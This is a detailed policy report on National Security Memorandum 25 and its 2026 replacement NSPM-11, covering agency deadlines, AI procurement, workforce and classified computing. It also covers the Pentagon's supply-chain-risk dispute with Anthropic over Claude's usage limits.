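# NSM-25's directives for adopting AI in US defense and intelligence agencies

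## The memorandum, the agencies it bound and their deadlines

President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024, ordering US defense, intelligence and other security agencies to adopt advanced AI quickly and under safeguards. President Donald Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). NSM-25 was in force for 589 days, only the first 88 of them under Biden, so most of the work of carrying it out fell to the Trump administration.

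### An order without Congress

A national security memorandum is a written instruction from the president to the officials who run the security agencies. Presidents have given such instructions various names (George W. Bush's were National Security Presidential Directives), but the name has no legal weight. *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), a Justice Department opinion for the president's counsel, concludes that a directive has the same legal effect as an executive order. Unless the document provides otherwise, both stay in force after the president leaves office until a later president acts. Unlike an executive order, a directive need not appear in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and may be classified, according to EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), a privacy group's guide to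 these orders. Biden released most of NSM-25 but withheld a classified annex, mainly about threats from adversaries.

The public text, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has 26 addressees, from the vice president to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. It binds agencies because their heads answer to the president, and it is up to the president to act if they neglect it. Under Section 8, the memorandum creates no right that an outside party could enforce against the government in court. The same section makes every task subject to existing law and to the money Congress has appropriated.

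Congress did not pass NSM-25, so a president could revoke it without Congress. *The National Security Memo on AI* (Shaw, 2025), a post written in a personal capacity for the Institute for Law & AI, explains that presidents are generally free to revoke, replace or modify their predecessors' memoranda.

NSM-25 assigns most of its tasks to named departments. Its rules on supervising AI apply instead to "covered agencies", which are all 18 organisations of the intelligence community and any other agency when it uses AI as part of a national security system. A national security system is an information system used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work. Such an agency would therefore have to follow the rules for AI on its classified network but not for AI in its payroll software. The definition of covered agencies excludes the Executive Office of the President, which houses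 the president's own staff.

### Where it came from and why its authors were in a hurry

Biden had asked for the memorandum in section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110, his broad order on AI of 30 October 2023. Drafting took about a year, officials said in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI* (2024).

Section 2 sets three objectives for the United States: to lead the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI; to have its government use powerful AI, with appropriate safeguards, for national security; and to keep building an international framework for governing the technology. The orders on adoption fall under the second objective and are mostly in section 4. Much of the rest of the memorandum covers other subjects, such as visas for foreign specialists, permits for data centres and the testing of companies' models before release.

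Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued for haste in a speech at the National Defense University, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). He said that American companies led in AI but that their lead was not guaranteed. He warned that the country could have the best team and "lose because we didn't put it on the field", since a rival that deployed its models faster could gain the advantage even if America's were better.

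Sullivan gave no figures for how far the agencies lagged, and readers have to infer his explanation for the lag from the remedies he proposed. Private firms had built the new systems, so agencies had to learn to work with AI companies and cloud providers that were not their usual contractors. General-purpose models cost far more to train and run than earlier, narrower tools, so agencies should share computing power. Officials also needed clear rules, because "uncertainty breeds caution". Sullivan compared such rules to the safety standards that let early railroads run trains faster.

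Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) made a more mundane version of the same point in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Staff in a huge bureaucracy worry about breaking rules they have never heard of, and a list of forbidden and permitted uses removes some of that worry. This is plausible, though neither Sullivan nor CSIS gave evidence of how large the effect is. Trump's White House later blamed Biden-era rules for the delay.

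NSM-25 also sets no target for adoption, such as a number of users, systems or models by a given date. It therefore gives outsiders no standard for judging whether adoption became fast enough, though they can ask whether a task's required product was delivered on time.

### Reading a task

Shaw counted more than 80 mandatory assignments to agencies across the whole memorandum. The assignments vary widely in what they require, and many have nothing to do with adopting AI.

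Some directives specify a product and a deadline. Within 150 days, the Department of Defense had to evaluate whether it could develop and share AI with selected allies. The memorandum lists what the evaluation had to cover, so anyone with access to it could check that nothing was missing. The required topics were possible partner countries, forums for approaching them, concepts for joint work, ways of testing the results, and existing agreements to build on.

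Other duties had no end date. Each agency that used AI on national security systems had to take all appropriate steps, "on an ongoing basis", to speed up the approval of such AI. No single document would prove whether an agency had done this.

Some tasks left the decision to the agency. When planning computing facilities, the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the intelligence community had to consider whether large-scale AI was relevant to their missions. They had to build for frontier models (general-purpose systems near the best performance of the time) only "where appropriate", so an agency could have considered the question, built nothing and still complied.

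NSM-25 gives the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy 120 days each to arrange rapid testing of AI models, the first for cyber threats and the second for nuclear and radiological ones. The National Security Agency "shall develop" its capability, while the Department of Energy "shall seek to develop" its own. The National Security Agency would therefore have missed its deadline if it lacked the capability after 120 days, but the Department of Energy might have met its deadline by trying to develop one.

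### Who reported to whom

For coordination, NSM-25 created the AI National Security Coordination Group, due within 45 days. Its members were Chief AI Officers, the officials in each agency responsible for promoting AI use and managing its risks. They came from eleven bodies:

- the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security
- the Office of Management and Budget, which is the White House budget office
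- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency

The Chief AI Officers of the Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence co-chaired the Group. The Group, which could not give anyone orders, had to "consider ways to harmonize" policies on developing, accrediting, buying, using and evaluating AI, and to set up a committee on AI talent by day 90.

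By day 270, seven bodies each had to send the president a "detailed accounting" of their work on every task, including those in the classified annex, and a plan for further action. The seven were the Departments of State, Defense, Commerce and Energy, the intelligence director's office, the US mission to the United Nations and the US Agency for International Development. The four intelligence agencies in the Group were to send their accounts to the intelligence director, who had to attach them in full. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security had tasks and seats in the Group but did not have to submit such a report. By day 365, the Group had to send the national security adviser a joint report on how far agencies were consolidating their AI systems and making them work together. Both kinds of report were then due every year for at least five years.

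All of these went to the White House, and nothing in NSM-25 required anyone to publish them, even though they would best show which tasks agencies completed. The lack of a public report is therefore weak evidence that an agency missed a task. A few products were more likely to be published. For example, departments' guidance on governing AI in national security systems had to be unclassified and public "to the extent feasible and appropriate".

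### The calendar

NSM-25 counts its deadlines in days from 24 October 2024. The table converts them into dates, with examples of what fell due.

| Day | Date | Examples of tasks due |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 November 2024 | Working group on buying AI |
| 45 | 8 December 2024 | Coordination Group |
| 90 | 22 January 2025 | Talent committee; review of intelligence priorities |
| 120 | 21 February 2025 | Training opportunities for agency staff; testing for cyber threats |
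| 150 | 23 March 2025 | Minimum cybersecurity guidance; evaluation of joint work with allies |
| 180 | 22 April 2025 | Departments' guidance on governing AI |
| 210 | 22 May 2025 | Recommendations on purchasing rules |
| 240 | 21 June 2025 | Support for using AI in biosecurity |
| 270 | 21 July 2025 | Seven reports to the president |
| 365 | 24 October 2025 | Coordination Group's joint report |
| 540 | 17 April 2026 | Guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research |

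Trump took office on 20 January 2025, 88 days after the memorandum was issued. Only the 30-day and 45-day tasks had fallen due by then, and the next batch was due two days later. Agencies could finish early, and Shaw, writing that January, expected Biden's White House to complete the review of intelligence priorities before it left. But almost all the substantive work remained. This would have been true whoever won the election, since Biden was not a candidate, and CSIS had pointed out before the vote that a new president would be in office for many of the deadlines.

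Allen and Goldston also cautioned that the memorandum did not make it any easier to reform hiring, contracting, legal review and cybersecurity policy, all long-known barriers to AI that agencies had struggled to reform before. Without new legislation, they added, the executive branch could do little to increase funding for a large build-out of AI infrastructure. They made this point only about infrastructure, but under the appropriations clause in section 8 it applies to all of NSM-25's tasks, none of which came with new money. Sullivan had acknowledged the problem in his speech, saying that he wanted Congress to fund the memorandum's requirements and reporting "strong bipartisan signals of support".

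### From the 2025 reviews to NSPM-11

On Trump's first day in office, the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for NSM-25. The new order also directed the new national security adviser to review every Biden-era national security memorandum and recommend by 6 March which ones to rescind. Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) required senior advisers to review all actions taken under the revoked order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind, as appropriate, those that stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". Both reviews covered NSM-25, although neither order mentions it by name.

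NSM-25 survived the rescission of Executive Order 14110, at least formally, although it borrows that order's definitions and relies on its task force for AI talent. On the Justice Department's reading of the law, a directive stands until a president acts against it. Trump's next list of rescissions, in the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025) of 14 March, had 18 entries. Two were national security memoranda, one on the national security workforce and one on arms transfers, but NSM-25 was not listed. In an episode of a legal podcast from before late July 2025, Just Security's *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, the host described the AI memorandum as "still in place" so far. The clearest sign that it had remained in force is that Trump rescinded it in June 2026.

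The memorandum's legal force does not show that agencies kept carrying out its directives in 2025. Shaw had noted that a president could informally tell agency heads to stop or change their work on parts of the memorandum before issuing any formal policy, and such an instruction might leave no public record. By the time of the rescission, every first deadline in the public text had passed, but only one round of the annual reports had come due.

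Trump signed NSM-25's replacement on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", without listing that guidance, and attributes "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" to earlier administrations. The White House's *Fact Sheet* adds that NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors, but cites no provision or agency in support. How sharply the new policy departs from the old is disputed. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Michael Horowitz, a former Department of Defense official, sees "more continuity than change".

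NSPM-11 has four pillars:

- Adoption means getting the most advanced models to national security staff without delay and removing unnecessary barriers.
- Adaptation means using commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, with custom or in-house systems where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.
- Assurance covers reliability and control, and includes a demand that no company be able to disable or materially alter a system without the government's knowledge and approval.
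- Accountability makes commanders and agency heads answerable for lawful use, and bars the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

Under NSPM-11, officials had until 3 September 2026 (day 90) to update Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, and to produce a policy for governing AI in national security systems, a computing roadmap and another classified annex. By 3 October (day 120), they had to deliver revised procurement processes, a training curriculum, exchanges for sharing data and models, and standard testing methods, among other things. NSM-25 ended on the day NSPM-11 was signed, three months before the policy to replace its governance rules was due. NSPM-11 does not renew the Coordination Group. It requires agencies to review their policies every year, but it does not require task-by-task accounts like those that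 seven bodies were due to give Biden's successor in July 2025.

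## Buying AI systems and working with private companies

Under section 4.1(d) of NSM-25, security agencies needed to define more clearly what they wanted from AI systems and make it easier for AI companies with little government experience to work with them. The tasks the section then assigns could have changed the purchasing rules only slowly, if at all. Meanwhile, the Department of Defense bought frontier models from several companies and had a dispute with one of them over the terms.

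### The working group and its six aims

By day 30, the Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had to set up a working group on buying AI, both for their own agencies and for use on national security systems. By day 210, the group owed written recommendations to the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, the officials who oversee the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government purchasing. The White House text gives the recommendations six aims:

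- objective metrics for the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI systems
- faster purchasing, within the existing regulation and with checks on safety risks
- simpler processes, so that companies without experienced contracting teams can compete
- competitions that attract many bidders, for example by requiring systems to work together and giving weight to technical capability
- shared use of AI across agencies, where appropriate
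- freedom for agencies with special authorities or missions to follow other policies

Some of these aims conflict. For instance, every exception made under the last one gives newcomers another set of rules to learn.

The Council only had to "consider proposing" amendments, so it could have complied by reviewing the recommendations and proposing nothing. This duty had no deadline and covered only recommendations that might apply across the whole government.

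NSM-25 did not require the working group to publish its recommendations. Any amendment to the regulation would be public, but a simpler rule would be poor evidence that anyone had acted on the recommendations, because Trump ordered a rewrite of the entire regulation in April 2025, about five weeks before they were due.

The last purchasing task was open-ended. The Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had to "seek to engage" with AI companies, defense companies and investors to learn which new capabilities were coming.

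### How a small company would make a sale

An intelligence agency might want a good document-summarising model on its classified network, but the model might come from a company with twenty engineers and nobody who has ever answered a government request for bids.

The delay starts before companies bid, when the agency has to write down what it wants. A requirement for "accurate summaries" is too vague to enforce in a contract. Agreed metrics, such as the share of summaries that contain an invented fact or omit an important one, would let the agency set a threshold and let companies test their models in advance. But a model can pass a general test and still do badly on the agency's own reports. NSM-25 left evaluation for national security use to the agency considering the model, rather than to the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that was to run voluntary tests of companies'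 models. The agency would therefore still have to evaluate a model that had done well in the institute's tests.

A large contractor has a department to handle the paperwork for a bid, while a smaller company would have to take engineers off its product or hire a consultant. NSM-25's directives to simplify processes and speed up purchasing were meant to help with this. But each form the government drops may have provided useful information, such as who owns the company or where its training data came from.

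If the engineers need access to classified information, the company also needs a security clearance. The purchasing tasks do not mention this obstacle, and NSM-25 refers to faster clearances only as a way to recruit government staff. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went through 18 months of vetting for its Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's lawsuit against the government. A small company could instead supply its model through a contractor that already has clearance, but it would then depend on that contractor for access to its customer. The Department of Defense has used Anthropic's national security models in a similar way, through partner companies' platforms, since March 2025.

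The last step before use is accreditation, the formal security approval a system needs to run on a government network. NSM-25's standing order to speed up accreditation set no target time, so an agency that cut the wait from twelve months to eleven could say it had complied.

Fast adoption conflicts most sharply with testing when agencies buy language models, because the models change so often. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. The court said that cloud providers and the Department of Defense then test each new model before it goes into operational use, and that Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. If a company releases a better model every four months and each approval takes six, its classified users will always be at least one version behind.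 Skipping the tests for new versions would close the gap, but would also put an unexamined system on a classified network.

NSM-25 gave the director of the National Security Agency, as "National Manager" for national security systems, 150 days to issue minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI on those systems. Departments then had to include the guidance in their own rules on governing AI, which were due 30 days later. With a common minimum, a company could prepare much of its security evidence once instead of starting again for each agency. The minimum would still be a new requirement for a company with no security staff, and agencies could ask for more.

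### How the government bought frontier models

Agencies began using AI systems before new purchasing rules were in place. The Department of Defense began using Claude in 2024 in connection with military operations, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In June 2025, the department and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, authorised Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified cloud work.

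In July 2025, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into use across the department. It also made agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI that summer. In August, Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced a separate deal to offer Claude to all three branches of government.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California does not mention NSM-25 in its account of how Anthropic came to work for the government. The working group is also unlikely to have strongly influenced the purchases. Its recommendations were due on 22 May 2025, less than two months before the Anthropic agreement, which left little time to amend a regulation and then buy under it. The memorandum may have encouraged officials less formally, but the purchases alone are not evidence that it did.

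In late 2025, the Defense Department was negotiating with Anthropic to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal platform for generative AI. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract for AI services. Companies could no longer keep their own list of forbidden uses, at least in new contracts. By May, the department had announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet on NSPM-11, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

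### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only written terms, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

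During the GenAI.mil talks in the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* instead dates the demand to January 2026, the month of Hegseth's strategy. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

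The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If his statement is taken at face value, the two sides disagreed less about these uses than about whether a supplier could rule them out. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

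Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave agencies such as the Department of Defense six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

Accounts differ on why a contract dispute ended this way. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, gave the government's version in a memorandum of 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on limits stricter than the law, claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain", become increasingly hostile in the press, and questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. He later explained that the approval role referred to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have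 to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The questioning was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier.

Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for publicly opposing the two uses. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California largely agreed. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policies, and noted that Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to the use in question. She also cited an email about a new contract that Michael sent Anthropic on 4 March, two days after his memorandum, in which he wrote "we are very close here".

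The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained that Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws, the defense procurement statute 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Much of the argument is about what counts as a supply-chain risk. The procurement statute defines it as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, which awkwardly describes a supplier that states its restrictions openly in a contract.

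Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded its authority under the procurement statute. She rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim and its claims against several agencies, and left the government free to end its contracts with the company lawfully.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the 2018 Act. In April it refused to suspend the designation because it was reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI supplier during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it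 unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reasoning that under the Act, a supplier that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its own restrictions is not the kind of risk that justifies a ban.

Lin's ruling was still in effect after that decision, so one designation had been struck down and the other upheld. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it. That forecast is based on a small sample, three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

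The designation under the procurement statute was also narrower than Hegseth's announcement. The Justice Department told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to Hegseth's department, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for that department's national security systems. The law firm Wiley reported this in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The government remained interested in Anthropic's technology. In April 2026, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Anthropic's new Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

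### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

Trump signed NSPM-11 while both cases were pending. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), the full text of the memorandum, responds to the dispute without naming Anthropic.

Section 2(c) requires that no company be able to disable or alter a system without approval. It also rules out any power to degrade a system or prevent its use. Agencies must ensure this "through contractual clauses or other means". The small company in the example might have to remove a licence key that switches its model off when a payment is late.

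NSPM-11 does not supply contract wording, so how far this reaches will depend on each contract. A clause that forbade only remote interference would have left Anthropic's two limits intact, since Lin found that the company could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. Barring suppliers from restricting any lawful use would remove both limits. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues in Nguyen and Horowitz that the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what is lawful.

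Section 3(b) requires agency heads, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. NSPM-11 does not define how many incidents make a pattern. The requirement also covers subcontractors. Agencies may end a contract for default, when the supplier has failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year for needs such as urgent operations, testing or sharing intelligence on threats, and must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. An agency could therefore keep a supplier it could not quickly replace. Horowitz asks how the United States would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

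Section 4(a) gave the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies until 3 October 2026 to revise their purchasing processes so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from multiple vendors. This is more direct than NSM-25's approach of sending advice to a council that could ignore it.

On 20 October the Department of Defense issued guidance on buying language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) links it to Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" and a White House budget office memorandum, not to NSPM-11, so it is weak evidence that the department met the 3 October deadline. The guidance gives contracting staff templates for requiring that models follow these two principles. The requirement is mandatory, but staff may adapt the wording to each purchase. Suppliers must give the department enough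 information to judge whether a model complies, which would mean more paperwork for small companies.

### Did NSM-25 foster dependence on one vendor?

The text of NSM-25 gives little support to the White House's charge that the memorandum "fostered dangerous single-vendor dependencies". Section 4.1(a) calls for competition in choosing contractors, and the working group's recommendations were meant to give the government "a wide range of AI systems". The strongest support for the charge is section 4.1(k), which directed the Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to enable consolidated purchasing of general-purpose AI that several agencies could share. Consolidated purchasing can concentrate orders on one supplier, but it can also be done through a joint contract with several.

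Some evidence suggests that the Department of Defense had come to rely on Claude. Trump's order gave the department six months to stop using the model, and Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply it. But Hegseth also told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, and no source links any such reliance to NSM-25. The department made its agreements with four AI companies in 2025 and announced its agreements with eight for classified networks in May 2026, while the memorandum was still in force. The record therefore gives little reason to blame NSM-25 for dependence on a single supplier, though the memorandum may not have caused the growth in suppliers either.

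## Finding skilled staff, computing power and shared systems

An agency that buys a frontier model also needs staff who understand it and, for secret work, approved computers to run it on. NSM-25 included orders on both and encouraged agencies to share models and hardware instead of each building its own.

### Hiring, clearances and training

NSM-25 required the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies to revise their hiring and retention policies "as appropriate" during reviews they would have held anyway, and set no deadline. The new policies had to identify financial, organisational and security obstacles to hiring, and to cover governance, ethics and policy posts as well as technical ones. Agencies also had to consider scholarship-for-service programmes, in which the government pays for a student's degree and the student then works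 for the government.

Security clearance is one of those hurdles. A company can put a new engineer to work within weeks, while an intelligence agency must first investigate that person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. NSM-25 directed agencies to use expedited clearance procedures, again "as appropriate", but did not specify how much faster the process should be.

By 21 February 2025, the same agencies had to identify education and training opportunities to improve their staff's AI skills. A list of existing courses might have been enough, since the task did not require anyone to attend one.

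The Coordination Group had until 22 January 2025 to set up a National Security AI Executive Talent Committee of senior AI officials from member agencies that chose to join. The committee was to write common procedures for recruiting and keeping AI specialists, and to send a representative to the talent task force under Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked that order two days before the committee was due, so the representative may have had no task force to join. There is no obvious public sign that the committee formed, though nobody was required to announce it.

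### Foreign experts

NSM-25 made it a national security priority to help noncitizens with AI skills enter and work in the United States. The Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security had to use "all available legal authorities" to attract them and, after vetting, bring them in quickly. By 22 January 2025, the national security adviser had to convene agencies to explore faster visa processing for people working with sensitive technologies. One option was to narrow the criteria that trigger an extra security review of an application.

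These tasks would have done little directly to staff the agencies, because noncitizens generally cannot hold a security clearance. The memorandum justified them by citing national competitiveness. Most of the newcomers would presumably have worked for companies and universities, whose technology the agencies might later buy.

The Council of Economic Advisers had to deliver an analysis of the AI talent market in the US and abroad by 22 April 2025. It was not among the seven bodies required to report to the president on their tasks, so those reports would not have shown a failure to deliver the analysis.

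In January 2025, Shaw thought the hiring and training tasks would probably survive under Trump in some form, but was unsure about the immigration ones. Trump had repeatedly cut H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers in his first term, but defended them before returning to office, while his advisers disagreed. NSPM-11 contains no visa or immigration task.

### Counting the workforce and cutting it

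Judging whether the hiring orders worked requires knowing how many AI specialists the agencies had at the start. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates the executive branch for Congress, found that the Department of Defense could not fully identify its AI workforce or the posts that needed AI skills. The department had defined AI work roles but had not coded them in its personnel databases.

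In August 2024, the department said it needed more money, planned to code the roles by September 2026 and estimated that it would finish related guidance by the end of March 2027. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information, and all three of the audit's recommendations remained open, though the department had partly addressed one. Outsiders know even less about the intelligence agencies, several of which keep the total size of their workforce secret.

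The government then began to shrink its workforce. On 28 January 2025, six days after the Talent Committee was due, the Trump administration offered federal employees paid leave until the end of September if they agreed to resign. A month later Hegseth froze civilian hiring at the Department of Defense, with possible exemptions for posts essential to national security. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) reports that the department approved about 53,200 deferred resignations and hired about 59,500 fewer civilians in 2025 than in recent years. Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* reports a loss of roughly 78,000 positions that year, about a tenth of the civilian workforce. These totals do not count AI specialists separately, and they may have left at a different rate from other staff.

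Spokespeople for the Chief Digital and AI Office repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop how many employees had accepted the resignation offer, although an official wrote that the office had not dismissed any probationary staff so far. Budget documents later showed that the office had abolished its chief technology officer's directorate, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*. Eleven of the 14 employees at the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists, planned to take the offer, and the director was leaving too, according to TechRadar's *The entire Pentagon defense technology team is resigning*.

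The office has since become harder to track. It changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office after Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that by late November the office's website named only the head and his deputy. An anonymous source told Vincent that several other senior posts were vacant.

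### Recruiting again

By mid-2026 the administration was trying to attract technologists through methods such as job websites for students, postings shared by several agencies and special technology programmes. The Biden administration had used all of these, as Newhouse (2026) pointed out in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*. OPM is the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.

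OPM's Tech Force, a two-year programme, had brought in about 500 engineers by mid-November, according to *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026). They went to various agencies, so the total does not show how many work on national security. The Department of Defense has its own branch, War Force, whose launch Graham (2026) reported on 30 June in *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*. In August, OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and set a government-wide goal for at least 33% of external hires to be early in their careers, according to *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026).

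Section 5 of NSPM-11 directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers, along with OPM's "novel talent programs". War Force fits that instruction, although officials may have planned it before Trump signed the memorandum.

By 3 October 2026, OPM also had to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of outside experts whom agencies could call on as needed. The reserve might help with a sudden incident or a difficult evaluation, but it would be less useful to an office that needs the same engineer every day to keep a system running. Crowell & Moring's briefing *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* notes that NSPM-11 does not explain how the government will create the reserve. The law firm asks whether participation could become an informal expectation for companies seeking defense or intelligence contracts.

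NSPM-11 set the same deadline for an AI for National Security Curriculum, which the intelligence director and the Department of Defense had to "develop and implement". That is a firmer duty than NSM-25's order to identify training opportunities. The curriculum must teach relevant staff to use AI in line with official guidance and keep them informed about what frontier models can and cannot do. NSPM-11 does not require officials to publish the curriculum.

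### Hardware for classified work

Agencies cannot use an ordinary commercial server to summarise a secret document, even with an AI model that has passed every security review. The server would hold classified information in its memory and possibly in its logs, so the server, its building, its network connections and the people who maintain it all need approval too.

The size of frontier models makes this expensive. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each takes one byte. A copy needs a terabyte of memory, which requires at least seven AI chips if each holds 150 gigabytes. An agency that needed the model on three separate networks, one for each level of classification, would have to buy or rent at least 21 chips. It also could not use spare capacity from the public cloud when many analysts were working at once.

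NSM-25 did little to make agencies acquire such hardware. It required them to consider large-scale AI only when they were already planning, building or renovating a computing facility. For any facilities built for frontier models, it named scientific research and intelligence analysis as the purposes, but not military operations. It did not specify an amount of computing power or a deadline.

The Department of Energy had to launch a pilot project by 22 April 2025 to test the performance and efficiency of "federated" AI and data sources at the scale of frontier models. In federated training, each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator, which combines them. This could suit agencies that cannot pool their files. But connections between sites are much slower than those inside a data centre, and the changes can reveal something about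 each site's data.

Shaw expected both computing tasks to continue because they seemed to match the new administration's interest in efficiency. That forecast is not evidence that the Department of Energy launched the pilot. The department had to describe its work in its July 2025 report to the president but did not have to tell the public.

The Department of Defense's agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, announced in May 2026, are indirect evidence that accredited hardware exists, because the models need it to run on those networks. The number of agreements does not show how much hardware there is, what it cost or who owns it. An agency can also expand its classified computing by renting capacity from a cloud provider instead of building a facility, and NSM-25's order would not have applied to that.

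NSPM-11 gave the president's science adviser and the director of the White House budget office until 3 September 2026 to produce a computing roadmap with the security agencies. The White House text says the roadmap should include new high-security AI facilities and a test range for national security uses of AI. Involving the budget office may help because it assembles the president's spending requests, but construction depends on money from Congress. There is no obvious public sign of the finished roadmap, and NSPM-11 does not require its release.

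### One model for many agencies

NSM-25's case for sharing AI systems is based on the range of tasks the new models can do. An agency might once have needed one program to translate messages and another to summarise reports, each with its own contract and security approval. A single frontier model can do both, and several agencies can split the fixed costs of testing and hosting it. Buying together can also lower the price. In 2025, the General Services Administration obtained deep discounts on AI tools for federal agencies from Google and other companies, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). However, a fault in a shared model affects every agency that uses it.

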